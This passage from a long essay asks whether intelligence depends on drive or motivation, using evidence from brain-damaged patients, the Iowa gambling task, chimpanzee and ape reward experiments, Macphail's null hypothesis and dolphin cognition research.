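Drive and intellect can also recover separately. LD recovered much of his drive but little of his intellect. Habib describes the opposite pattern in a travelling salesman of 58 who had small strokes on both sides of the thalamus, a relay station in the same circuit. The salesman's memory and abstract reasoning suffered at first but gradually recovered within a year, while he regained none of his drive. He still went back to bed or sat down in an armchair after getting dressed, and stayed there all day.

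There are only a handful of these patients, and different doctors examined them with different tests. Doctors also tend to publish striking cases, which leaves out many patients who lost a little of everything. Most of the evidence for intellectual loss without loss of drive concerns executive functions, which are only a part of intelligence. The cases make it likely that drive and executive functions depend on partly separate circuits, but they don't show a complete double dissociation between drive and intelligence.

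The claim that intelligence requires initiative is easier to test. It predicts that nobody who has lost all initiative will reason well, so any such patient who reasons well is evidence against it, even if nobody finds the opposite pattern. The professor is a good example, because he reasoned well for seven years without once starting a conversation with his doctor.

### EVR, who acted but chose badly

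The patient known as EVR, or "Elliot", had a different problem. He lost tissue on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, because of a brain tumour. In 1985 Eslinger and Damasio reported that his measurable intelligence was superior, but he could not meet his personal and professional responsibilities. This combination seemed so unlikely that people thought he was pretending to be ill. His behaviour remained stable for eight years.

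EVR acted without waiting for instructions, but he chose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities, and could not plan ahead (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006, *The somatic marker hypothesis*). *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes other patients with similar damage who lost money and social standing through their decisions. They had normal IQs and normal language, and they could solve logical problems in the laboratory and pass the Wisconsin test that the professor failed.

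These patients' test scores suggest that their intelligence had not collapsed, though anyone who judged them by wealth and position would conclude that it had. It had also collapsed under Sternberg's definition, which is based on a person's own standards of success, because the patients' choices no longer served their own interests. Gottfredson's definition is harder to apply because it includes both reasoning, which EVR could do, and planning, which he could do only on paper.

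Damasio noticed that these patients also expressed little emotion and felt little in situations that would normally have moved them. He suspected that this was why they made poor decisions. His somatic marker hypothesis says that signals from the body guide choice, in roughly the following way:

1. A person's brain learns to connect certain kinds of situation with the bodily states that accompanied them. Someone who has lent money to an unreliable friend may connect such loans with a sinking feeling.
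2. When a similar situation arises, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex helps to bring the state back. Sometimes the body really changes, and sometimes the brain only simulates the change.
3. The state marks an option as good or bad, even if the person doesn't notice it.
4. The person can then drop some options at once and reason carefully about the rest.

Damasio argues that without these markers, the options all look about equally good. The person must then either reason through each one, which is slow and error-prone, or choose on impulse.

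Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis seriously challenges a sharp division between intellect and motivation. If he is right, people need something like emotion to reason well about their own lives. He has since gone further and tied intelligence to staying alive. But the original hypothesis doesn't require sentience, because it allows markers to work without conscious feeling.

### What card players know

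The main evidence for somatic markers comes from a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card from two of the decks wins $100, and every card from the other two wins $50. The $100 decks also carry heavier penalties. One has a $1,250 penalty in every ten cards, while one of the $50 decks has a $250 penalty. Players aren't told that over ten cards they will lose $250 overall on a $100 deck and gain $250 on a $50 deck.

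Dunn and colleagues review the experiments that Damasio's laboratory ran with the game. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring the $100 decks. EVR played several times and never learned. The researchers also measured sweating by skin conductance. Everyone sweated a little more after wins and losses, but only the healthy players began to sweat more before drawing a card, especially from a bad deck.

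In a third experiment, the researchers stopped the game every ten cards and asked players what they thought was going on. Healthy players seemed to sweat before risky draws and to choose better before they had even a hunch about the decks. The researchers took this as evidence that bodily signals were unconsciously guiding the players.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with more specific questions. They found that players knew enough to choose well much earlier than the original researchers had thought. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain the good choices without hidden signals. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the new experiment had not included patients or measured skin conductance.

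Dunn and colleagues go further in their criticism. They point out that sweating before a risky draw can be interpreted in several ways, and that there is little evidence that signals from the body *cause* better play. Other theories fit the results equally well. They call the hypothesis elegant but conclude that it needs more support. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, adds that its supporters never formulated it clearly, and that it contains at least two hypotheses with different predictions.

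In the third experiment, half of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad and still chose badly, a result that matters whichever side is right. Like Mr. M at the bottom of the pool, they knew what would help them and didn't do it. Bodily signals might help a person find out which deck is better, or help them act on that knowledge. They would contribute to reasoning itself only in the first case, and these patients' problem looks more like a failure to act on what they knew.

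### Do ordinary IQ tests miss the damage?

Patients like EVR show that intellect can survive frontal damage, but only if the tests they took would have detected a loss. The psychologists John Duncan and Alan Baddeley doubted that the tests would. Their paper *The central executive component of working memory* distinguishes two kinds of intelligence test. The Wechsler adult test averages scores on many subtests, some of which depend largely on knowledge acquired long ago. Tests such as Cattell's Culture Fair use unfamiliar puzzles with simple shapes to measure fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems and the one most closely related to general intelligence.

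Duncan and Baddeley report on three patients with major frontal damage who scored 126, 130 and 128 on the Wechsler IQ test but 87, 109 and 99 on the Culture Fair test, an average of 30 points lower. The first patient ranked in the top 5% of the population on the Wechsler test and in the bottom fifth on the Culture Fair test. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) likewise found losses of 20 to 60 points in patients with superior Wechsler IQs.

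Some of this gap would appear in healthy people too, because anyone chosen for an exceptionally high score on one test will probably score closer to the average on another. Duncan and Baddeley also tested seven patients not chosen for their Wechsler scores. These patients scored 11 points lower on the Culture Fair test than similar people without brain damage, a smaller but still substantial loss.

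Larger studies disagree about where brain damage lowers fluid intelligence. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues studied 80 patients and traced the loss to particular areas of the frontal and parietal lobes (*Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*). A later study, described by Neuroscience News in *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*, found the loss largely in patients with damage to the right frontal lobe. That fits poorly with Duncan and Baddeley's first three patients, two of whom had left frontal damage. Researchers in Iowa found that 80 patients with prefrontal damage did about as well on matrix puzzles as 80 patients with damage elsewhere.

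The objection therefore weakens the evidence from EVR but doesn't refute it. His high Wechsler IQ is not enough to show that his reasoning was intact, but he was not one of the three patients with the large gaps, and he did not lose the areas that Woolgar and colleagues were interested in. The objection applies less to LD, who was tested with Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence.

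Duncan and Baddeley also found that people can remember a goal without acting on it. They showed people a rapid series of letters and digits in pairs, and asked them to read out the letters on one side only. Towards the end of each series, a plus sign meant they should switch to or stay on the right side, and a minus sign meant the left. Of 90 healthy adults, 15 ignored the signs throughout the first round, although all 90 could repeat the rule correctly afterwards. Five of the seven frontal patients failed as well. Nearly half of the 15 healthy adults began to follow the rule once the experimenter drew their attention to it.

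The adults who ignored the signs tended to have low Culture Fair scores. Duncan and Baddeley suggest that general intelligence may partly reflect a system that picks out the relevant goals in an unfamiliar situation and uses them to control behaviour. If so, picking out goals and acting on them is part of intelligence, even when the goals come from someone else.

### Whose goal is it?

According to Scientific American, patients with loss of self-activation pass intelligence tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them to continue. *Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction* (Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues, 1991) describes two patients who had no impairment on formal tests but needed "constant external programming" from other people. The paper compares them to robots. They could also be compared to language models, which wait for a prompt. A sceptic could credit these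 test scores to the patient and the examiner together, since the examiner supplies the motivation.

The examiner supplies only part of what a test requires, though. Duncan and Baddeley note that nobody tells a person solving a Culture Fair puzzle to consider shape, length and shading. The person has to discover that these matter and find an answer that fits them all. LD had to do something similar with Raven's matrices, so although the examiner gave him a reason to start and a target, he did the reasoning himself.

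So a person can reason well without initiative, as long as someone else starts the process. This does not show that a person can reason well without any goal, because LD had one while he worked on a puzzle. He took it from the examiner, as any child taking a test does.

It is harder to say whether these patients have goals when nobody is prompting them. In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) asked 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 with Parkinson's disease to squeeze a hand grip. When told how hard to squeeze, the two groups did equally well. In the other task, patients could win different sums of money, and a harder squeeze won more. Both groups' skin reacted to the money in the same way, but only the Parkinson's patients adjusted their grip to the sum at stake.

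Their bodies apparently reacted to the value of the money, but this did not affect what they did. If a bodily reaction is enough for having a goal, they had the goal of winning more and could not act on it, but if a goal has to show in behaviour, they did not have it. Parkinson's patients often suffer from apathy, and those in the experiment were not taking medication, so the experiment does not show that the other group valued money as much as healthy people do.

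All these patients had also learned to read, reason and take tests before they lost their drive. The professor had spent years getting up in the small hours to work, and he kept much of what he had gained after he no longer wanted to get up. Cases of people who lost their drive as adults cannot show whether someone who never had any would have become intelligent, so Wechsler could still be right that personality helps intelligence to develop.

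## Chimpanzees

Wanting something very much can hide intellect, just as too little drive hid it in the professor who waited for the first question. In the best-known demonstration, chimpanzees at Ohio State University kept losing candy because they could not stop pointing at it.

### Pointing at the larger pile

Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, describe a simple game for two chimpanzees:

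1. An experimenter shows two dishes with different numbers of candies, between one and six.
2. One chimpanzee, the selector, points to a dish.
3. The experimenter gives the candies in that dish to the other chimpanzee.
4. The selector gets the candies in the remaining dish.

The chimpanzee choosing between two piles of candy received the pile it did not point to, so it could get more by pointing to the smaller one. It pointed to the larger pile on nearly every trial. Boysen and Hallberg recount in *Primate Numerical Competence* that the researchers increased the difference between the piles, from one candy against two up to one against six, without any effect. They then swapped the animals' roles. The second chimpanzee had collected the larger share for 24 sessions while her partner chose badly, but she chose just as badly when her turn came.

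Both animals had learned Arabic numerals. One of them, Sheba, had earlier walked round three hiding places, looked at the oranges in them and picked the numeral for the total, doing better than chance from the start. So the researchers replaced the candy with numerals. If the selector pointed to a 2 rather than a 6, she received six candies. The chimpanzees reliably chose the smaller numeral from the first trial. When the researchers brought back the candy, the chimpanzees chose the larger pile again.

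On the first trial, the chimpanzees had not had time to learn the rule from the numerals, so they must have learned it earlier, during the sessions in which they seemed to be learning nothing.

Boysen and Berntson think the sight of the candy interfered with the chimpanzees' use of what they knew. A chimpanzee normally gets the bigger heap by reaching for it, and seeing a heap of candy triggers that reach before the rule can influence the choice. A numeral represents an amount but gives the animal nothing to grab. On this account, the chimpanzees had two conflicting motives. They wanted to end up with more candy, which required choosing the small pile, but they also had an urge to reach for the large one. The urge was stronger, much as it is in people who eat biscuits just before a dinner they are looking forward to.

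Three follow-ups narrowed down the cause. *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees* (Boysen, Berntson and colleagues, 1996) tested five chimpanzees without a partner, so nobody else got the candy. Over 320 trials each, the animals still chose correctly only 26% to 31% of the time, so rivalry did not explain their failures. All five improved immediately with numerals. In *Overcoming Response Bias Using Symbolic Representations of Number by Chimpanzees* (Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson, 1999), the chimpanzees chose between a numeral and real candy. They did about as well as with two numerals, so a single numeral was enough to overcome the candy's effect. *Size matters* (Boysen, Berntson and Mukobi, 2001) mixed large and small candies and found that the size of the pieces misled the animals even more than the number.

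In another version of the test, described by Boysen and Hallberg, the chimpanzees chose between piles of gravel and received the matching number of candies. Two animals did somewhat better than with candy, but the group as a whole did not improve significantly. Since gravel isn't food, part of the problem may be a habit of picking whatever looks bigger. Still, the gravel stood for candy, and the animals may have reacted to that. The results with numerals show that the chimpanzees had an ability they were not displaying, but not that desire was the only reason.

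### Apes that managed it with real food

Some apes can pass the reversed contingency task without numerals. In *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006) tested 18 apes at Leipzig Zoo: four chimpanzees, four bonobos, five orangutans and five gorillas. The apes chose between four raisins and one, or between four and none. The raisins were either in plain view or under coloured lids whose meaning the apes had already learned. Each ape had 30 sessions.

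At first the apes mostly chose the larger amount. In the last ten sessions, two chimpanzees, two bonobos and two orangutans chose better than chance in all four conditions, and one gorilla did so in three. The lids helped, but only after the first ten sessions. The apes found it harder to point to an empty dish than to a single raisin, even though a wrong choice left them with nothing when one dish was empty.

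Individual chimpanzees differed widely. With one visible raisin against four, a chimpanzee called Sandra was right every time in the last ten sessions, while another, Jahaga, was right a quarter of the time. When the smaller dish was empty, Jahaga was right on 2.5% of trials. She was not tested with numerals, which might have shown whether she understood the rule, and she did no better with the lids. Her score could reflect a strong urge or a failure to understand, and the Ohio chimpanzees' results don't justify crediting her with a hidden ability.

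Vlamings and colleagues suggest that years of number training may have made the task harder for the Ohio animals with visible food and easier with numerals. The animals also faced many more combinations of amounts, but that seems less important. In *How the great apes perform on the reversed reward contingency task II* (Uher and Call, 2008), apes that had already mastered the task could still do it 6 to 19 months later with new amounts, and two of six beginners also learned it.

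Ranking species by this test would be a mistake. Three-year-old children also have trouble with it, and Glady, Genty and Roeder (2012) found in *Brown Lemurs Can Master the Qualitative Version of the Reverse-Reward Contingency* that two of four lemurs mastered a version with different kinds of food. An individual's score can also change. In *Retesting reverse-reward performance in capuchin monkeys after 16 years*, Sugimoto, Anderson and Kuroshima (2026) found that the two monkeys that had once done best did significantly worse when retested, probably because of age.

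### Macphail's null hypothesis

If the wrong reward can make a clever chimpanzee look dim, it may do the same to a whole species. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed an extreme version of this idea. His null hypothesis was that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence. He exempted humans because he thought that only they have an inborn device for acquiring language. Two species would differ qualitatively if one had a mental mechanism that the other lacked, and quantitatively if both had the mechanism but one used it more efficiently.

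Fish, rats and monkeys do not do equally well on tests. Macphail attributed the differences to contextual variables, which are things other than intelligence that affect an animal's performance. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had introduced the idea in 1965. According to *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020), his examples included a task's sensory and motor demands, how hungry the animal is and how attractive it finds the reward.

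Some large differences between species have shrunk once researchers changed such variables. Zentall (2021), in *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans*, describes a test in which animals see a series of new pairs of objects and must learn which object in each pair hides a reward. A clever animal should need only one try with each pair, because the first choice reveals the answer. Monkeys got to about 98% correct on the second try, while rats reached only about 75% even over several tries. But rats have poor eyesight and an excellent sense of smell, and when other researchers used smells instead of objects, the rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys.

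Pigeons once seemed unable to grasp the idea of "same". They could learn to match a red light to a red light, but they did not apply the skill to new colours or shapes. Colombo and Scarf report that pigeons did apply it, as well as monkeys do, once they had to peck the sample 20 times before choosing and had trained with three samples instead of two. The extra pecks apparently made the birds treat the sample as something to match.

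The choice of reward can mislead researchers about humans as well. *What animals do not do or fail to find* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees and people could take a small amount of food immediately or wait two minutes for a larger amount. Chimpanzees waited 70% of the time and people only 20%. People were more willing to wait when the reward was money. A researcher who had tested people only with food might have concluded that they cannot plan for the future.

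### Can a failure always be blamed on motivation?

Macphail's hypothesis is weak because almost any result is compatible with it. A species that passes a test is credited with the ability, while a failure can be blamed on boredom, too little hunger or a dislike of the food. Macphail admitted that there is no finite list of contextual variables to rule out. By the same reasoning, someone could claim that chimpanzees would prove theorems if they cared about them, but that claim is worthless without independent evidence of what chimpanzees care about.

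Researchers still face this problem. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken* (2026), only one of 12 apes passed the first experiment. A few more passed after small changes to the procedure. The researchers could not tell whether the changes had revealed an ability the apes already had or the apes had learned a trick during testing.

*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) proposes several ways to tell lack of interest from lack of ability. The most useful here is a baseline test, an easier task with the same apparatus and the same kind of reward. Many mammals can find food after watching it move behind a screen, but fail when it moves inside a container and they have to work out where it dropped out. Success on the easier task shows that they want the food and can handle the set-up, which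 makes lack of interest a poor explanation for failure on the harder one. Lack of interest is still possible, since an animal might be willing to concentrate on a short puzzle but not a long one.

Bastos and Taylor also point out that great apes, parrots and crows pass the harder version while several closer relatives of the apes fail it. A fair test should be easier to design for a lemur and an ape than for a parrot and an ape, so they conclude that unsuitable tests are not the whole explanation and that species do differ in intelligence. Colombo and Scarf agree with Macphail that there are no differences in kind among the vertebrates they reviewed, but they think species differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions before an ability appears. That comes close to conceding a difference in intelligence, because a mind that can use an idea only under special conditions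 is less flexible.

*The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2021), Colombo, Scarf and Zentall's editorial on a collection of papers about Macphail, reports that almost all the contributors found no differences in kind and most accepted differences of degree. So the strict hypothesis has few defenders left, but its warning about contextual variables has become standard advice.

Both sides treat hunger and the appeal of a reward as things to adjust before judging an animal's intelligence. That would make no sense if they thought motivation was part of intelligence, the way goodwill is part of kindness.

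### Apes compared with toddlers and students

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) is the largest comparison of apes and humans on the same tests. It covered 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking hidden food, comparing amounts or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution or understanding pointing.

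On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half as many. Herrmann and colleagues think that young children have a special set of skills for learning from other people, rather than simply being more intelligent in general. They think these skills give children access to what people in their culture already know.

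According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers picked an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, which makes the tie on physical tasks less surprising. Older children would have easily outperformed the chimpanzees. The main finding is the gap in social skills, but it also depends partly on context, because the demonstrators were human and the children had spent their whole lives with humans. A chimpanzee may be less interested in what a person is pointing at, or less practiced at working it out.

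In another famous comparison from 2007, a chimpanzee seemed to outperform students. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed numerals on a touch screen, covered them with white squares, and had chimpanzees and students touch the squares in numerical order. Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports that the students and a young chimpanzee named Ayumu both got about 80% right when the numerals stayed visible for about two thirds of a second. At 210 milliseconds, the students dropped to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed close to 80%.

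But Ayumu had practised for many sessions and the students had not practised at all. In one later experiment, two people who practised caught up with Ayumu, and in another, two university students who practised did substantially better than he had. Ayumu's memory is still impressive, but the contest mostly measured training, a contextual variable that this time made humans look worse.

### Changing their minds

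Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, studied how chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda reason about evidence. Each chimpanzee got a clue about which box held food, chose a box, got another clue and could then choose again. Some clues were weaker than others. For example, hearing a box rattle was a weaker clue than glimpsing the food. In the first two experiments, the chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the second clue was stronger and keep their first choice when it was weaker.

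404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes the later experiments, which ruled out some simple explanations. When the experimenter took away the box with the strong clue, the chimpanzees chose the box with the weak clue over one with no clue, so they had kept the weaker evidence in mind. Shaking the same box twice persuaded them less than dropping in another piece of food, so they were not just counting clues. In the last experiment, a box rattled, and the chimpanzees tended to abandon it after the experimenter showed that it contained a stone.

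Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Krywko for *The evolution of rationality* (2025) that the animals followed the evidence in about 80% of cases, and that about 18 of 20 individuals showed the expected pattern. Engelmann takes the stone experiment as a sign that chimpanzees can reflect on their own reasons. The philosophy paper *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* separates evidence about the world from evidence about whether other evidence is any good. The stone could be either, since a chimpanzee might take it as a sign that the rattle was misleading or just as a reason to expect no food in that box. In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved, accepts that the animals reflect but leaves open what form their thoughts take without language.

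The chimpanzees worked for food in both Uganda and Ohio, but the food led them to make mistakes only in Ohio. In Uganda, they gave the right answer by reaching for the food that was most likely to be there, while in Ohio they had to avoid reaching for the food. Desire interfered with reasoning only when it called for a different movement from the right answer, and otherwise it was the reason the animals took part.

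Some such results hold up less well in other groups. In one puzzle, each of two pairs of cups hides one treat. An ape that sees an empty cup should infer that the treat is in the other cup in that pair, and an ape that sees a treat should try the other pair. An earlier group of chimpanzees switched pairs 52% of the time after seeing an empty cup and 85% after seeing a treat. Guessing would give about 66% in both cases. In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (2025), the figures for a mixed group of apes were closer to chance, at 60% and 69%, and the chimpanzees among them did not show the effect. The researchers suggest that the groups may have differed in their experience of searching for hidden objects, or of cognition research in general.

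### Did primate intelligence evolve for gaining advantage?

A defender of the link between intelligence and status could set these experiments aside and look at where the ability came from. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey noticed that apes in laboratories solve problems they never seem to face in daily life. The gorillas he had watched in the wild had plenty of food and few enemies. He suggested that the hard problems in an ape's life come from other apes. Unlike a fruit tree, a rival reacts to an ape's plans, so social life resembles chess, in which every move changes the position.

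Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected work on this social intelligence hypothesis in *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988) and presented a more cynical version of it. In one of their examples, a young baboon came across an adult female who had just dug up a root. He looked around and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased her away, and he ate the root. On this view, animals that were better at deceiving rivals, choosing allies and seeing through tricks left more offspring, so intelligence spread.

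Chimpanzees use their intelligence against competitors. In *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access to food* (2024), a chimpanzee could tilt a seesaw to change where a piece of food would come out. The animals tilted it in 25.9% of trials when the food was heading where a dominant chimpanzee could also reach it, and in 9.6% when it was heading where only they could reach it. They did it much less when they first had to walk past the device that released the food, which took more self-restraint. Two never did it.

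Birds provide some support too. Bastos and Taylor cite pinyon jays, which live in flocks of up to 500 and outperform the less sociable western scrub-jays at working out an order from partial information. But such differences have other sources too. Among crows and their relatives, species that store food do better on spatial tasks than species that don't, though both do about equally well on a task with colours.

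If the hypothesis is right about primates, the argument from wealth and position would seem stronger, because the purpose of intelligence would be to gain an advantage over others. Some philosophers define organs by the function that explains why they evolved. On their view, a heart that has stopped is still a heart because its function is to pump blood.

Even on that definition, an organ's function doesn't show what its owner wants. Hearts pump blood in people who have never heard of circulation. Similarly, an intellect that evolved because it helped apes outwit each other could belong to an ape or a human with no interest in outwitting anyone. If evolutionary origins did determine which motives intelligence requires, the intelligence of food-storing birds would have to include a wish to bury seeds, and nobody proposes to look for that wish in humans.

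The hypothesis also covers advantages that an animal can gain without rising in rank, such as by making friends, sharing food or keeping out of fights. Moll and Tomasello (2007) argue that a species' social skills fit the kind of social life it leads, and that cooperation shaped human thinking. If they are right, the wish to work with others is as good a candidate for a part of human intelligence as the wish to get ahead of them.

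The experiments support the same conclusion. The Ohio chimpanzees chose the same way when the rival was removed, and the Ugandan chimpanzees weighed clues about boxes when no rank was at stake. In Leipzig, orangutans, which spend much of their lives alone, did as well as the more sociable apes. These results don't show that an ape could have become intelligent without caring about other apes, because every animal studied came from a long line of ancestors that cared about each other.

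Chimpanzees compete for rank, form alliances, look after their young and lose self-control around candy, so they share many of our drives. This makes them poor evidence against the claim that an intelligent being must have human-like drives of some kind. They are good evidence against only the narrowest claim, that it must want money or a career.

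## Dolphins

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), humans and dolphins each believe they are the cleverer species. Both base this on the fact that humans have come up with the wheel, New York and wars, while dolphins have only played in the water.

Both sides in the joke agree on the facts, so the facts can't settle which species is cleverer. Real dolphins have no cities or money. They may be less able than humans, they may be able enough but have no hands and live in a sea where nobody can light a fire, or they may not want such things. To conclude from the missing cities that dolphins are not very intelligent is to assume the first explanation, much as the argument from wealth and position does with people who have no money.

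### Why there are no dolphin cities

Researchers can try to separate these explanations by removing one obstacle at a time. For example, they can give dolphins a problem that doesn't require hands and reward the right answer with fish. If the dolphins want the fish and understand the set-up but still fail, they probably lack the ability. If they succeed, the researchers can stop the rewards and see whether the dolphins carry on, which is evidence of what they want. This method works for small problems but not for projects as large as building a city.

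Chimpanzees, unlike dolphins, have hands and live on land, but they have no cities either, so a suitable body is not enough. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and the first cities are about 6,000 years old, so anyone who judged human intelligence by cities would have underestimated it for about 98% of that time. The biologist Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, points out that researchers usually attribute our effect on the planet to domesticated plants and animals, cooperation and culture, rather than to individual intelligence.

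Early humans did have fire and stone tools, though, and dolphins have nothing comparable. Dornhaus also considers human abstract thought and flexibility unmatched. Dolphins' lack of cities is only weak evidence that they are less able than humans, but that doesn't mean the two species are equally able.

### The encephalization quotient

One popular shortcut is to measure the brain. Large animals tend to have large brains because they have large bodies, so the psychologist Harry Jerison proposed comparing an animal's brain with the brain one would expect in a typical mammal of its size. The result is the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

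EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

Because the exponent is two thirds, expected brain weight rises more slowly than body weight. An animal eight times as heavy as another is expected to have a brain only four times as heavy, because 8^(2/3) is 4.

For a dolphin weighing 170 kg, or 170,000 g, the cube root of the weight in grams is about 55.4, and the square of that is about 3,070. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain weight of 368 g. The actual brain weighs about 1,600 g, which is 4.3 times as much.

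| Species | Body | Expected brain | Actual brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 194 g | 1,350 g | 7.0 |
| Dolphin | 170 kg | 368 g | 1,600 g | 4.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 45 kg | 152 g | 400 g | 2.6 |

EQ is a poor measure of intelligence, although the dolphin's second place in such tables is probably the main reason people think dolphins are the second most intelligent animals. A person who goes from 65 kg to 100 kg drops from an EQ of 7.0 to 5.2 with no loss of intelligence, and whales and dolphins carry a lot of blubber. *Is Dolphin Cognition Special?* (Güntürkün, 2014) reports EQs among whales and dolphins from 0.16 in blue whales to 4.95 in rough-toothed dolphins, although blue whales have far larger brains. EQ also ignores how many nerve cells a brain contains and how they connect. Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) found that overall brain size predicted the test performance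 of non-human primates better than EQ did.

Lori Marino published the best-known EQ figures for dolphins in 1998. In a discussion on the blog Southern Fried Science, she called the idea that dolphins are the second smartest animals a caricature of her data.

In 2006, the neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that dolphins' large brains evolved to produce heat when the oceans cooled over 30 million years ago, and not for thinking. *A claim in search of evidence* (2008) rejected this and defended the view that the brains support complex thought. According to an essay in Inference (2020), Manger had used incorrect water temperatures for several species, and the relationship between temperature and relative brain size disappeared once other specialists corrected them. Refuting the heat hypothesis doesn't show how intelligent dolphins are, which researchers have to judge from the animals' behavior.

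### Following instructions

The psychologist Louis Herman studied dolphins in Honolulu for over thirty years. *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition* (Herman, 2010) summarises the results. In his best-known work, two bottlenose dolphins learned artificial languages. Akeakamai, or Ake, learned one made of a trainer's arm and hand gestures, and Phoenix learned one made of electronic sounds. The researchers could construct more than 1,000 commands from about 50 words, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Thinking About Dolphins*.

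Word order mattered in both languages. The dolphins could tell an instruction to take the ball to the hoop from one to take the hoop to the ball, so they were not just picking out familiar words and guessing. They understood sentences of up to five words, including new combinations. Ake got 23 of 24 sentences right on one test, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Dolphins Are Getting the Word From Trainers*.

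Herman also wanted to know whether the gestures stood for objects or merely triggered actions. He taught Ake to press one paddle for "yes" and another for "no" when a trainer asked whether an object was in the tank. With one object in the tank, she was right on 92% of the 36 trials where the trainer asked about that object and 94% of the 18 where the trainer asked about a different one. With three objects in the tank, her scores fell to 72% and 78%, still well above chance. She apparently understood signs for objects that were absent.

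The dolphins' responses to faulty sentences are harder to explain as routine. When a trainer asked for something impossible, such as taking a tank window to a surfboard, the dolphin usually stayed put and stared at the trainer. Sometimes it took something movable to the surfboard instead, but it never tried to move the window. When a sentence contained an extra object, Ake typically found a shorter, grammatical instruction within it and carried that out.

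Another dolphin, Elele, learned gestures for nine parts of her body and then received new instructions, such as to touch a frisbee with her dorsal fin. She correctly followed 80% of 60 instructions to touch an object and 68% of 50 instructions to toss one. Herman puts the chance of success by luck at 11%.

These results are strong evidence that dolphins can reason about symbols, but they come from very few animals and only test whether the dolphins understood commands. Ake and Phoenix did not use the languages to converse. The tests also depended on the dolphins' patience. Herman told the Los Angeles Times that a dolphin "gets angry waiting" during memory tests, so a wrong answer after a long delay could reflect irritation as well as forgetting.

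### What dolphins whistle to each other

Wild dolphins communicate without being taught by humans. Early in life, a bottlenose dolphin develops a signature whistle, whose pattern of rising and falling pitch differs from those of its companions. In a 2006 experiment, Vincent Janik, Laela Sayigh and Randall Wells played computer-made versions of these whistles that kept the pattern but removed the individual's voice. Nine of 14 dolphins turned towards the loudspeaker more often when they heard a relative's whistle, so dolphins can identify a whistle's owner from the pattern alone.

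King and Janik (2013) played wild dolphins copies of their own signature whistles and those of other dolphins. The dolphins called back to copies of their own whistle but generally not to the others. Signature whistles therefore work somewhat like names, although a dolphin develops its own whistle rather than being given one by others.

Only about half of the whistles that free-swimming dolphins make are signature whistles. In *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types by wild dolphins* (2025), Sayigh and colleagues describe other whistles that many dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida, share. When the researchers played one of these, dolphins tended to move away, so it may be an alarm. Dolphins seem to produce another when something unexpected happens, and the researchers suggest it works as a query. These interpretations are preliminary, but if they are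 right, dolphins share signals about events as well as names for each other.

Also in 2025, Google announced DolphinGemma, an AI model that predicts the likely next sound in a sequence of dolphin sounds. Google built it with the Wild Dolphin Project, whose founder, Denise Herzing, has recorded Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas since 1985. The model can help researchers find recurring patterns, but predicting a sound doesn't reveal what it means. Nobody has yet shown that dolphins have anything like the open-ended grammar of human language.

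### Who bothers to look in the mirror?

In 2001 Reiss and Marino reported that two dolphins, Presley and Tab, recognised themselves in mirrors. The researchers drew on parts of the dolphins' bodies that the animals couldn't see without a mirror. Grimm (2011), in *Are Dolphins Too Smart for Captivity*, describes how the dolphins swam to the mirror and twisted to inspect the marks. As a control, the researchers sometimes only pretended to mark the dolphins.

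The control did not work well. Güntürkün points out that in the first experiment, the dolphin also began spending more time at the mirror after sham marks. In the second experiment, the longer visits after marking may have come largely from trials where the researchers had covered or removed the mirror. A dolphin has no hands to touch a mark, so it can only turn its body, and people can easily read too much into this movement.

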